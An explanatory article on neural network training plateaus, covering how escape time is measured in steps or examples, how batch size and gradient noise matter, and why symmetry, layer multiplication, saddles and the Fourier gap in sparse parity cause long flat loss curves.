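# Why neural networks can sit on long training plateaus, and how training length and batch size affect escape

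## What does it mean for a network to be stuck, and how is the wait counted?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the process of changing those weights until the function gives useful outputs. The errors usually shrink gradually, but on some tasks they barely change for thousands of updates, often staying at the level of random guessing, and then fall quickly. The flat stretch is called a plateau, and the point where the error starts to fall quickly is the escape. A flat curve doesn't reliably show whether more training would help. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* warns that a long period of constant loss can give a "false sense of convergence".

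### Loss, gradient and step

The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers, averaged over examples. Classification networks are usually trained with cross-entropy loss. The network assigns a probability to each class, and the loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the right class. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

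The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope. Since it is expensive to compute the gradient over all the data, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of B examples. Leaving out an optional term that shrinks the weights, the update that Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write down is:

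new weights = old weights − η × (sum of the B examples' gradients) / B

Here η is the learning rate, a multiplier that sets how far the weights move. Each update is called a step, or an "iteration" in Google's glossary. In that glossary, SGD means only training with a batch of one, whereas in research papers it mostly means training with any batch smaller than the whole data set.

An epoch is one pass through the training set, so N training examples and a batch size of B give N/B steps per epoch. With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 50, that is 20 steps. Multi-pass training goes through the same fixed set repeatedly. In online training, every batch contains new examples, so there are no epochs. Barak and colleagues work mainly in the online setting, which makes plateaus easier to study because the network has no fixed set to memorise.

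### Counting in steps or in examples

The number of examples seen equals the number of steps times the batch size. A million examples is 10,000 steps at batch size 100, but 1,000 steps at batch size 1,000.

Suppose that a network leaves its plateau after 6,000 steps with a batch size of 100 and after 900 steps with a batch size of 1,000. The larger batch escapes almost seven times sooner in steps but later in examples, since it uses 900,000 examples and the smaller batch uses 600,000. If the larger batch needed 1,200 steps, still far fewer than 6,000, a budget of one million examples would run out with the network still at chance. Which count matters depends on what is being measured. Steps have to run one after another, so their number determines the waiting time when the hardware can process a whole batch in parallel. The number of examples determines how much data is used and, roughly,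 how much computation.

The difference is large at realistic sizes. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* describes a standard image classifier that takes 450,000 steps to go through 1.28 million images 90 times at batch size 256. Using the full data set for each of those steps would require 5,000 times as much computation. For language models, the natural unit is often the token (a word or piece of a word), and a batch with a fixed number of tokens holds fewer sequences as the sequences get longer.

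A larger batch makes the gradient at each step more accurate. Gradient noise is the random difference between the batch's gradient and the gradient over all data. It averages to zero over many draws, but any single draw is off in some direction. If the gradient of one random example has variance σ², the sum of B independent ones has variance Bσ². Dividing that sum by B to get the average divides its variance by B², which leaves σ²/B. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 therefore cuts the variance tenfold, but the typical error, its square root, falls only by a factor of about 3.2. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, small batches therefore gain much from any increase, while a very large batch already approximates the full gradient and has little noise left to remove.

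Less noise helps only if the underlying gradient points in a useful direction, which depends on the shape of the loss around the current weights. A local minimum is a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero and the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Curvature is how fast the slope changes as the weights move in a given direction.

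### Chance level

A network with no information about the input does best on K equally common classes by assigning each a probability of 1/K. Its accuracy is then 1/K and its cross-entropy loss is ln K. With two classes, that is 50 percent accuracy and a loss of about 0.69; with ten, it is 10 percent and about 2.30. A freshly initialised classifier tends to start near this loss. In Calvin University's teaching notebook *MNIST with PyTorch*, students explain why their first loss on handwritten digits is roughly log(10). If some classes are more common than others, the best constant prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency, and the loss is lower than ln K.

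Loss and accuracy can disagree, so a claim that a network is "at chance" needs both. A network that is confidently wrong has a loss far above ln K. A network can also have perfect accuracy with a loss almost exactly at ln K, because an answer counts as correct if it has the highest probability, even by a tiny margin. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, prove that this can persist through training. Starting from specially constructed weights, their network classifies every training example correctly while its training loss stays within about 0.02 of the chance value of ln K. Over the same period, its accuracy on unseen examples rises from 0% to 100%.

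### Four flat curves

A network is most plainly stuck when it does no better than chance on the whole task. Barak and colleagues trained networks on sparse parity, a two-way classification task. Each input is a random string of n signs, and the label depends only on whether k hidden positions contain an even or odd number of −1s. With n = 50 and k = 3, most of their networks went a long time without visible progress, and then their error fell rapidly. For an idealised network trained in continuous time, they proved that error stays at or above 49 percent for nearly all the time before convergence. The plateau depends on the network as well as the task. In two-layer networks with 100 or 1,000 hidden units and a polynomial activation function (the nonlinear operation inside each unit), error on parity fell from the start.

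A curve can also be flat above chance, because the network has solved only the easy part of a task. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The first output is a copy of the first input, and the networks learned it early, while accuracy on the later outputs stayed poor and the overall loss stayed high. If such a network guesses the other fifteen outputs, its average accuracy is about 12 percent, against 6 percent for pure guessing, which is easy to overlook on a plot that runs from 0 to 100.

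In other tasks, the partial solution is a shortcut whose maximum accuracy can be calculated. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained transformers on documents that assign values to items, update them, and end with a query for an item's latest value. Before the networks learned to look up the item, they copied the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. That rule is right one time in three in the easiest layouts and about 6 percent of the time in the hardest, whereas a random guess among the 512 possible values would be right 0.2 percent of the time. Measuring the loss separately for each output often reveals such partial solutions. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, did this on a task with 16 output bits and found that each sudden drop in the total loss came from the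 network learning one more bit.

A network can also fit its training data and still fail on anything new. If its accuracy on unseen data rises long afterwards, this is called grokking. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), test accuracy jumped to 1 at around step 8,900 with strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. Without weight decay, it was still near 0.01 after 50,000 steps. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained a network from ordinary random weights to add numbers modulo 31. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, all 20 runs had every training example right and a training loss that varied by less than 8 percent, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90 percent. They used the full data set at each step and updates of fixed length, so the weights kept moving however small the gradient became, which plain SGD does not guarantee. Baherwani and colleagues distinguish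 grokking from the earlier cases by the training loss, which drops suddenly in abrupt learning but in grokking has already converged before accuracy on unseen data improves. Online training cannot produce this gap in the same way because training and test loss then practically coincide, as Gopalani and Hu note of their own runs.

Finally, a well-trained network can keep changing while its validation error, the error on data held back for checking, stays flat. Dive into Deep Learning explains that with a constant learning rate and noisy gradients, the weights keep fluctuating around a minimum and never settle. This network has already learned, but the flat error alone doesn't show whether more steps would still improve it. An automatic rule that stops training once validation loss no longer improves will treat it the same as a network that is still at chance on parity.

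### Detecting a plateau

Measuring escape time requires a rule for when a plateau begins and ends. Reddy, Sabatini and Safaai (2026) give an unusually explicit one in *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment*. They study digit recognition in networks that send the error back to earlier layers through fixed random connections, instead of using the exact gradient calculation of ordinary training, but the rule carries over to other networks. They measure the loss on a fixed validation sample every ten steps and smooth it over five readings. They count a plateau when the smoothed loss stays within 3 percent of the loss of the best constant answer for at least 50 steps, with accuracy no more than 5 percentage points above the frequency of the most common class. The plateau ends at the first later reading below 90 percent of the constant answer's loss.

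Their network has ten separate yes-or-no outputs, so the constant answer gives a loss of about 3.25, not ln 10. The loss must stay between roughly 3.15 and 3.35, and the plateau ends when it drops below about 2.93. Slow drift between 3.15 and 2.93 therefore counts towards the plateau. By this rule their networks stalled for several hundred steps, while matched networks with ordinary training passed the same level without a pause. Because the rule is tied to chance, it would miss a network stuck on a partial solution whose loss is well below that of the constant answer. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan instead call a window a "10% plateau" if the highest training loss in it exceeds the lowest by at most 10 percent, at whatever level. Their definition includes networks stuck on partial solutions, but also networks that have finished learning.

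Many papers count steps from the beginning of training, rather than from the start of the plateau, until some threshold is reached, and the thresholds differ widely. Baherwani and colleagues, on a task with four symbols, stop counting when the loss first drops below 1.3, which is 6 percent below the chance level of ln 4, or 1.39. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained transformers to find the relevant item in a sequence, and mostly counted until the loss had fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, a drop of 80 percent. A "plateau length" of 5,000 steps would therefore describe a different event in each paper.

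How much the choice of threshold matters depends on how steeply the loss falls during the escape. For a simplified model with sequences of length T and items of d numbers each, Zucchet and colleagues derive an escape time of (T√d / 2) × ln(εT√d), where ε is the fraction of the loss that has to disappear. With T = 512 and d = 64, requiring a 20 percent drop instead of 80 percent shortens the calculated wait by about a sixth. In their experiments with repeated data, some networks left the plateau and then improved slowly. A threshold of 0.1 would have counted part of that slow descent as waiting, so they used 0.4 for that comparison. They acknowledge that this change partly explains why two of their plots, which ought to agree, do not. On another task they set the threshold at 5 percent accuracy, because the loss from random guessing varied with vocabulary size.

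In grokking, the dependence can be more drastic. According to *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), the length of the plateau depends on the target test accuracy, and if weight decay exceeds a threshold that also depends on that target, the network almost surely never reaches the target.

Thresholds combined with sparse measurements can also make a gradual change look sudden. Baherwani and colleagues estimated when public language models acquired particular skills by taking the midpoint between the last saved copy that failed and the first that succeeded. The copies were mostly 1,000 steps apart, so an estimate can be off by 500 steps in either direction. They also tracked the probability of the correct answer, which involves no threshold, and it rose sharply too. Liao and Liang avoid the threshold by placing the escape where the loss falls most steeply on logarithmic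 axes, near step 4,600 in one of their runs.

Escape times in steps also depend on the learning rate. When Reddy and colleagues varied their learning rates together over a tenfold range, the network went through much the same sequence of states and the exit time scaled as 1/η, so halving the rate doubled the wait. Comparing batch sizes without adjusting the learning rate may therefore reveal little about how fast training could have been at each size. According to the Toronto slides, Shallue and colleagues used a more careful protocol in 2019, tuning the learning rate separately for each batch size and counting the steps to a fixed validation loss.

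A badly chosen threshold can even cause a stall. Some training software lowers the learning rate whenever the loss fails to improve by a set minimum amount. *Fast neural network surrogate for multimodal effective-one-body gravitational waveforms* (2026) reports that this went wrong on networks whose validation loss falls by several orders of magnitude. Once the loss was about as small as the set minimum, no improvement could be large enough to count, so the software kept cutting the learning rate while the loss was still falling, and training soon stopped.

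## Why can the loss stay flat when a solution exists?

On a long plateau, the gradients that would improve the network are tiny, even though much better weights exist elsewhere. This happens for two main reasons. First, hidden units that start out alike receive similar gradients, so they keep computing the same thing. Second, each layer multiplies the signal passing through it, so while all the layers have small weights, changing any one of them hardly affects the output. Most networks have both problems, but researchers can study each one separately in simple models.

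### Symmetry between hidden units

If two hidden units have identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights, their gradients are also identical, so every training step changes both by the same amount. They stay identical throughout training, and together they can do no more than a single unit with twice the outgoing weight. Random initialization makes exact copies practically impossible, but near-copies can form, and the network then behaves like a smaller one until the differences between them grow.

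Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, calculated how this happens when a "student" network learns to match the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. The student sums its hidden units' outputs with a fixed weight of 1, so only the incoming weights change and multiplication between layers plays no part. Each step uses one new random example. When the number of inputs is very large, the whole run can be described by a few equations for the overlaps between units, which are the inner products of their weight vectors.

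When the student and teacher networks each have three hidden units, the student quickly reaches a plateau where each of its units has the same overlap, about 0.26, with every teacher unit. The error there is 0.0203, whereas the same formula gives 0.5 for a student that always outputs zero. The plateau is therefore a partial solution in which each student unit has learned a blend of all three teacher units. This gets most of the output right, but no student unit matches a particular teacher unit.

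The blended state is unstable. If a student unit overlaps slightly more with one teacher unit than with the other two, the gap grows exponentially, but at first this growth barely changes the error. The length of the wait depends on the size of the initial gap. Saad and Solla drew the initial overlaps from between 0 and 10⁻¹². A gap of 10⁻¹² must grow by a factor of 10¹¹ to reach 0.1, which takes about 25 time constants (one time constant is the time the gap takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7). Starting with a gap a million times larger would shorten the wait by about 14 time constants. Such small initial overlaps make the plateau unusually long, since random weight vectors with 10,000 inputs typically overlap by about 0.01. The time constant is inversely proportional to the learning rate and, in networks with many hidden units, roughly proportional to their number.

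Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, extended the analysis to networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The student's units first learn the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function collectively, without any of them matching a particular teacher unit. The estimated time until a sizeable share of the units specialise grows as w^r / (log w)^(r−2), where w is the width and r is the lowest degree above two in the activation function's expansion in Hermite polynomials. For r = 3, doubling a large width multiplies this time by a little under eight.

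Symmetry also affects the shape of the loss. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved that a point of zero gradient in a network with H − 1 hidden units gives rise to lines of such points in a network with H units. One such line comes from replacing a unit that has outgoing weight v with two copies that keep its incoming weights and have outgoing weights λv and (1 − λ)v. The outgoing weights add up to v, so the larger network computes the same function for every λ, and its gradient is still zero. A large network can therefore stall at the best solution of a smaller one. The result doesn't depend on the target or the loss function, and it covers most of the usual bell- and S-shaped activation functions.

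### Multiplication between layers

The second cause appears on its own in a chain of k layers with one unit each and no nonlinearity. There is nothing to swap within a layer, so symmetry between units cannot cause a delay. The chain multiplies its input by a₁a₂…a_k. If the correct multiplier is 1 and the inputs have variance 1, the loss is

loss = ½ (1 − a₁a₂…a_k)²

and gradient descent with very small steps changes the first factor at the rate

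da₁/dt = (1 − a₁a₂…a_k) × a₂a₃…a_k

with matching equations for the others. The bracket is the remaining error, which is close to 1 on the plateau. The rest is the product of all the other factors, and this is what makes the gradient small. If every factor starts at the same small value a, they stay equal, and the growth law is approximately

da/dt = a^(k−1)

Growing from a₀ to a takes ln(a/a₀) units of time for k = 2, and (a₀^−(k−2) − a^−(k−2)) / (k − 2) for k of 3 or more. Growing from 0.01 to 0.5 therefore takes ln 50, or about 3.9 units, with two factors, 100 − 2 = 98 with three, and (10,000 − 4)/2 = 4,998 with four. Including the bracket adds less than 0.15 to each figure. One step with learning rate η covers η units of time, so at a learning rate of 0.01 these times correspond to roughly 390, 9,800 and 500,000 steps.

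| Factors that must grow | Time to reach 0.5 from 0.1 | From 0.01 | From 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 98 | 198 |
| 4 | 48 | 4,998 | 19,998 |

With two factors, every doubling takes the same 0.69 time units, but with four, the first doubling, from 0.01 to 0.02, takes 3,750 units, three quarters of the total wait. Over that period the chain's multiplier rises from 10⁻⁸ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, a change too small to see on an ordinary loss plot.

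In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) found the same scaling in linear networks with many units per layer. If α is the scale of the initial weights and L is the number of layers, the escape time grows as log(1/α) for L = 2 and as α^−(L−2) for deeper networks.

The law also holds for a broad class of nonlinear networks, because smooth activation functions such as tanh are nearly linear close to zero. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved this for networks with a single output. They also showed that the escape time depends on how many layers start with small weights, not on the total depth. A ten-layer network with two such small layers therefore has a logarithmic wait, like a two-layer network. To test this, they fitted one constant at a single initial scale and predicted the escape times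 at other scales. The predictions agreed closely with simulations for one to six small layers, and with networks trained on images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets.

The escape time in the formula is also inversely proportional to Γ, which measures the linear correlation between the inputs and the target. Γ is the length of the vector you get by multiplying each input vector by its target value and averaging over the data. Two features of the target can each correlate with the inputs but cancel in this average, which lengthens the plateau. If Γ is zero, as in the sparse parity task with three hidden positions, the formula is undefined, and the network has to learn from a weaker, higher-order signal.

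### One plateau after another

A network with all its weights at zero sits at a saddle, which is why small initial weights produce a plateau at the start of training. After leaving that saddle, the network may go straight to another. Jacot and colleagues trained a four-layer linear network to reconstruct a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3, meaning a matrix made of three independent components. The loss had three plateaus, each near a saddle, where the network had learned zero, one and two components respectively. They proved what happens between the first two saddles and conjectured the rest. In two-layer linear networks, according to *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026), the time spent near each saddle grows with the logarithm of 1 over the initial scale, while the time taken to move to the next saddle doesn't depend on that scale. Smaller initial weights therefore make the loss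 curve look more like a staircase. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that gradient noise does not fundamentally change this sequence in deep linear networks.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends the account to fully connected, convolutional and attention layers. In this theory, a "unit" can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. On each plateau, the network computes something that a narrower network of the same type could compute, and each escape brings one or a few more units into use. Symmetry creates the saddles, because equal units stay equal and, in many architectures, a unit with zero weights stays at zero. Multiplication then determines which units or directions grow first.

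That selection follows from the growth law. When each unit has three factors, as in a simplified attention head, the largest unit increases its relative lead. By the time a unit that started at 0.01 has reached 0.5, one that started at 0.005 has only reached 0.0098, so it is still close to zero when the next plateau begins. With two factors, the second unit would have reached 0.25, so the units keep their relative sizes and grow together. The stages then come from the data, because a component of the target that correlates half as strongly with the input grows at half the exponential rate. When the stronger component has grown 50-fold, the weaker one has grown only about sevenfold.

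Zhang and colleagues tested this distinction in simulations. When they made all the correlations equally strong, a linear network kept only its first plateau, while attention without softmax still had several. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus, because with more random starting values, the largest ones lie closer together. Adding units to the linear network made little difference. These results fit the proposed mechanism better than a general claim that wider networks learn faster.

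Not all networks follow the staircase. Two-layer tanh networks with small initial weights line up their units early in training, as linear networks do, but Zhang and colleagues found that this alignment does not generally lead them to a saddle with one effective unit. Near-identical units can still produce a single plateau. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) used gradient descent to train two tanh units for two million steps on 100 examples of a function that one unit could represent. The weights first approached a region where the network is equivalent to a smaller one, which produced a plateau, and then moved slowly near the correct function. When the targets contained random errors, the correct function was only a saddle of the training loss, and the network eventually left it to fit the errors.

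They call this a "saddle-saddle-attractor" scenario. It adds a second flat stretch, where the network has already learned the true function and further training makes it worse on new data. They conjecture the full sequence and support it with simulations. They proved a narrower result, that if the errors in the targets are small enough and the weights stay bounded, the best fit to the training data is, with high probability, unique apart from swaps and sign changes of the units.

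### The size of the initial weights and inputs

Larger initial weights shorten the wait, and the table above shows that this effect grows with the number of factors. Halving the starting value from 0.01 to 0.005 adds only 0.7 time units with two factors, but doubles the wait with three and quadruples it with four. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the plateaus gradually shortened as the scale of the random initial weights increased. Sufficiently large random weights generally remove the staircase, because the network no longer starts near any state in which it behaves like a narrower network.

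Greater width can shorten or lengthen plateaus, depending on the scale of the initial weights. Jacot and colleagues set the variance of each initial weight to w^−γ, where w is the width. For γ below 1, a wide linear network starts close to a solution and far from any saddle, and its plateaus disappear as width grows. For γ above 1, it starts close to a saddle, and its plateaus get longer as width grows. At γ = 1, their length stays roughly constant. Zhang and colleagues instead drew the weights from the same distribution at every width, so adding units did not make the initial weights smaller.

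Starting with large weights can avoid the plateau but make the network worse at predicting data it hasn't seen. Jacot and colleagues tested this by training networks to fill in a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1 from a fifth of its entries. Networks with large initial weights predicted the missing entries about as badly as, or worse than, always predicting zero. With small initial weights, the test error approached zero because training reached the simplest solutions first.

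Small inputs also slow learning. In the simplified law, the growth rate is Γ × a^(k−1), so halving every input while keeping the targets the same halves Γ and doubles the wait. Small inputs have a stronger effect on symmetry plateaus. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, used statistical mechanics to extend Saad and Solla's equations to inputs of any variance, and solved them for two student units and two teacher units. As the variance fell, the plateau became lower and its length grew faster than 1 over the variance. In a linear network, training time grows exactly as 1 over the variance. Halving the inputs cuts the variance to a quarter, so a linear network takes four times as long, and the plateau in the nonlinear network lengthens by a larger factor.

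With S-shaped units, the plateau is longer and lower when the inputs are small, because the units then operate on the nearly straight middle part of their curve. The sum of several linear units depends only on the sum of their weight vectors, so the output is the same however that total is divided among the units. Failing to specialise therefore raises the loss only slightly, which keeps the plateau low, but the gradient towards specialisation is also weak, which makes the plateau long.

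Yoshida and Okada applied this to two data sets, MNIST and Iris, a small collection of flower measurements. The mean input variance is about 15.9 for Iris and about 0.112 for MNIST, and visible plateaus are common when training on Iris but not on MNIST. They suggest that networks trained on MNIST may still pass through long plateaus that are too low to notice.

### Why a saddle delays training and a local minimum can stop it

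Near a simple saddle, the loss behaves like ½(x² − y²), where x and y are distances from the saddle in two directions. Gradient descent shrinks x and multiplies y by 1 + η at each step, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and y starting at 10⁻⁶, y takes 145 steps to reach 1. If y starts at 10⁻¹², it takes 290 steps. Gradient descent never escapes the saddle if y starts at exactly 0, but a random start has zero probability of hitting that value. At a local minimum, gradient descent with small steps never escapes.

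A product of three or more factors creates a flatter kind of saddle. When all the factors are zero, the slope and the curvature both vanish, so the weights don't even grow exponentially away from the saddle. The wait is much longer and follows the power laws in the table. In the limit of very small initial weights, Jacot and colleagues proved that linear networks with two or three layers escape the first saddle with probability 1. For deeper networks they could prove only a probability of at least one half, though they expect it to be 1. Even at ordinary saddles, escape may come too late to be useful. Rawal and DeWeese cite a 2017 proof that plain gradient descent can take exponentially long to get past a series of them.

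The two cases can't be told apart from the loss curve alone, and some plateaus involve both. Fukumizu and Amari constructed lines in weight space where two copies of a unit together produce the original unit's output. The network computes the same function everywhere on such a line, yet some stretches can be local minima and others saddles. They started a network with three tanh units near one of the local minima and trained it on 100 examples, one at a time. The error hardly fell for about 50,000 passes through the data, or five million steps, and then dropped steeply. In their explanation, random differences between examples moved the weights along the line until they reached a stretch of saddles. Full-batch gradient descent has no such randomness and would have stayed where it was.

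It is uncertain how often ordinary training gets caught this way. The proof that these local minima exist covers networks with a single output, and in networks with several outputs, every point on the corresponding lines is a saddle. Zhang and colleagues also report that the saddles their networks reached were not of this shared-copy type, but had units near zero or units whose weights were proportional to, or combinations of, other units' weights.

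## Is the network searching at random or making progress that the loss does not show?

The escape formula for deep networks relies on a linear correlation between inputs and target, and sparse parity has none. Networks still learn it after a long period at chance accuracy. One explanation is that gradient noise moves the weights at random until they reach a solution. Another is that the weights move steadily towards a solution from the start, but this barely affects the loss. Barak and colleagues tested both explanations, and their evidence favours steady progress.

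### The task and why partial guesses earn nothing

In sparse parity, the input is a string of n signs, and the label is the product of the signs at k hidden positions. The label is therefore −1 if those positions contain an odd number of −1s and +1 if they contain an even number. For example, if n = 5 and the hidden positions are 1 and 3, the input (−1, +1, +1, −1, +1) has the label (−1) × (+1) = −1.

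A learner who guesses positions 1 and 2 predicts x₁x₂. Multiplying this prediction by the true label, x₁x₃, gives x₂x₃, because x₁² is always 1. That product is +1, meaning the guess is right, for exactly half of all inputs, even though one of the two guessed positions is correct. Guessing positions 4 and 5, which are both wrong, does equally well. For any n and k, only the exact set of positions beats 50 percent, so the accuracy of a guess doesn't show whether it is close.

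With n = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 possible sets. About 15 examples contain enough information to identify the right one, since each label can at best halve the list. Finding it is computationally much harder. An algorithm that learns only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent essentially does, needs on the order of n^k such averages.

When all the labels are correct, the task can be solved by treating the examples as a system of linear equations. This shortcut stops working when some labels are wrong. Barak and colleagues flipped 49 percent of the labels at random in a task with n = 50 and k = 3, and networks with 100 hidden units still found the relevant positions. Training is therefore very unlikely to rely on this shortcut.

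### What the networks learned

In their main experiments, Barak and colleagues used online SGD on every combination of n = 10, 20 or 30 with k = 2, 3 or 4. They tried 15 kinds of network, including two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, single neurons with oscillating activation functions, and a network that multiplies k weighted sums together. They also varied the loss function, the distribution of the initial weights, and the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024 in powers of two. Each setting had 25 trials and a choice of four learning rates.

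Every combination met the criterion for success, which was that at one or more of the learning rates, at least 5 of 25 trials classified all 8,192 test examples correctly within 100,000 steps. This standard is lenient, so the result shows that learning is possible at every batch size, but not that it is reliable. With large enough batches, nearly all trials succeeded.

Three further settings met the criterion only with batches of at least 16. Two were networks with just k hidden units, the fewest that can represent the answer. The third was a transformer. Plain SGD worked on it in only a few small cases, so Barak and colleagues trained it with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

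The number of steps stayed below c × n^(αk), where c and α are small constants that depend on the network. If α were 1, doubling n would multiply the steps by 4 for k = 2 and by 16 for k = 4. The more detailed measurements of this scaling used a batch size of 32. Smaller batches made convergence times more variable, and larger ones slowed convergence.

### Four observations against random search

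The chance of drawing good weights at random falls exponentially with n, so blind search through weight space should take exponentially long in n, whatever the value of k. At n = 30, 2^n is about a billion, but the networks needed fewer than 100,000 steps. The number of steps also depended on k, although nothing in the initial weights favours functions of only a few inputs. This is evidence against blind search over weights, but not against random guessing among sets of k positions, which would also take about n^k tries.

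The spread of learning times is evidence against random guessing. A random guesser has the same chance of success at every try, so about 6.7 percent of runs should finish within a tenth of the median time, or 67,000 out of a million. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start, though some runs took much longer than the median. This pattern suggests that every run requires some minimum amount of work.

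The initial weights also mattered more than which random examples the network saw. When several runs started from the same weights but saw different examples, their loss curves and learning times were similar. Runs with different initial weights varied much more. If the network were finding the solution by chance through gradient noise, the particular examples drawn should have had a large effect.

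Finally, the power law broke down at larger n, where the exponent grew. Random guessing among sets would keep the exponent the same at every size. The main finding, n^(αk) scaling, therefore holds on small tasks but does not continue indefinitely at a constant learning rate.

An experiment on width also suggests that the network is not searching at random. A thousand independent random searches would succeed about a thousand times sooner than one, so a very wide network should learn much faster if its units were searching separately. Barak and colleagues varied the width from 1 unit to 3 million on three tasks with k = 3, with 1,000 runs in each setting. Beyond a certain width, learning got no faster. Extra units mainly made very long waits rarer.

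### The Fourier gap

If training isn't random, the gradient must contain some information about the hidden positions from the start. Barak and colleagues show where it is, using a single ReLU unit, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Let all its weights be 1, let n be odd, and let the loss be minus the output times the label. Averaged over all data, the gradient is

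gradient for weight i = − average of (label × xᵢ × M)

where M is 1 if most of the signs in the input are +1, and 0 if most are −1. M is therefore the result of a majority vote.

The label is the product of the k relevant signs. If position i is relevant, xᵢ appears twice in the gradient formula and cancels, which leaves a product of k − 1 signs. If position i is irrelevant, xᵢ is an extra factor and the product has k + 1 signs. The gradient for each weight therefore measures how strongly the majority vote correlates with a product of signs, k − 1 of them for a relevant weight and k + 1 for an irrelevant one.

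These two correlations differ in size. With k = 2, for example, a single vote predicts the majority better than the product of three votes does. For any even k, the gradient for a relevant weight is (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as for an irrelevant one. The difference between these two gradients is called the Fourier gap. The name comes from writing a function as a sum of parities, much as a Fourier series writes one as a sum of waves.

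With n = 31 and k = 4, the gradient is about 0.0025 in size for each of the four relevant weights and 0.0003 for each of the other 27, a gap of about 0.0022. The gradient from a single example is −1, 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the typical error in the gradient averaged over a batch of 32 is 0.125, more than 50 times the gap.

The gap's effect on the weights eventually exceeds that of the noise, because it grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise's effect grows only with the square root. The two effects are equal after (0.125/0.0022)², or roughly 3,200, steps, which use about 100,000 examples. Until then, random differences between the weights largely hide which ones are relevant. The gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed grows as n^(k−1).

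This estimate treats the gradient as constant, but the gradient changes as the weights move during training. Barak and colleagues suspect this is why the exponent worsens at larger n. The movement can also help, since the gap grew during training in ten runs with a sinusoidal neuron.

For odd k, the signal disappears in this example, because the product of an even number of votes is uncorrelated with the majority. The unit then needs a bias, a constant added to its weighted sum, to break the symmetry between +1 and −1. Without a bias, some of the networks failed on odd k.

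Barak and colleagues used this argument to prove that two-layer ReLU networks learn parity when k is even, the initial weights are ±1 and the batch size is on the order of n^k. For n = 30 and k = 4, n^k is 810,000, whereas their largest experimental batch was 1,024. At the batch size in the proof, the relevant positions stand out after a single step, so the proof does not cover the slow accumulation over many small batches that the experiments appear to show. They have only numerical evidence for the more common uniform and Gaussian initial weights. They calculated the gaps exactly for n = 15 and found that a fair share of random draws had gaps about as large as the majority vote's.

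### When luck does matter

The width experiment used fresh data at every step, but when the data set is fixed and limited, luck in the initial weights can determine whether a network learns the task at all. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, point out that each hidden unit has its own Fourier gap, which depends on its initial weights. A unit with a larger gap can identify the relevant positions from fewer examples, and a wider network is more likely to contain such a unit. In their experiments, with 50 runs for each combination of width and data set size, wider networks succeeded on smaller data sets. Some of these runs fitted the training data long before they generalised.

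They also proved how far width can replace data when each unit starts with only s nonzero weights, where s is less than k. The width then has to grow as (n/k)^s and the number of examples as (n/k)^(k−s−1). For k = 4, raising s from 1 to 2 increases the required width from order n/k to order (n/k)² and reduces the required number of examples from order (n/k)² to order n/k.

Neither width nor luck removes the underlying difficulty of the problem. For gradient descent with worst-case errors in the gradient, Edelman and colleagues proved that the product of the numbers of weights, steps and examples must exceed roughly half the product of the number of possible sets and the probability of success. A wide network does run a kind of parallel search in this setting, over many random starting points. Each unit still follows its gradient from its starting point, so this is compatible with the evidence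 that training does not wander at random.

### Measuring hidden progress

If the weights are making progress during the plateau, some quantity computed from them should predict how much longer the plateau will last. Barak and colleagues call such a quantity a hidden progress measure. The most direct one is the size of the weights on the relevant positions. In their plots for a single neuron, these weights gradually separated from the others while the loss was flat, and the loss fell visibly only once the relevant weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones.

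That measure is useless if nobody knows the relevant positions. Another measure is the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, which can be computed without knowing those positions. It should grow faster when some weights drift consistently than when all of them move at random. In the experiments, its curve on parity differed clearly from what random movement alone would produce, even while the loss did not improve.

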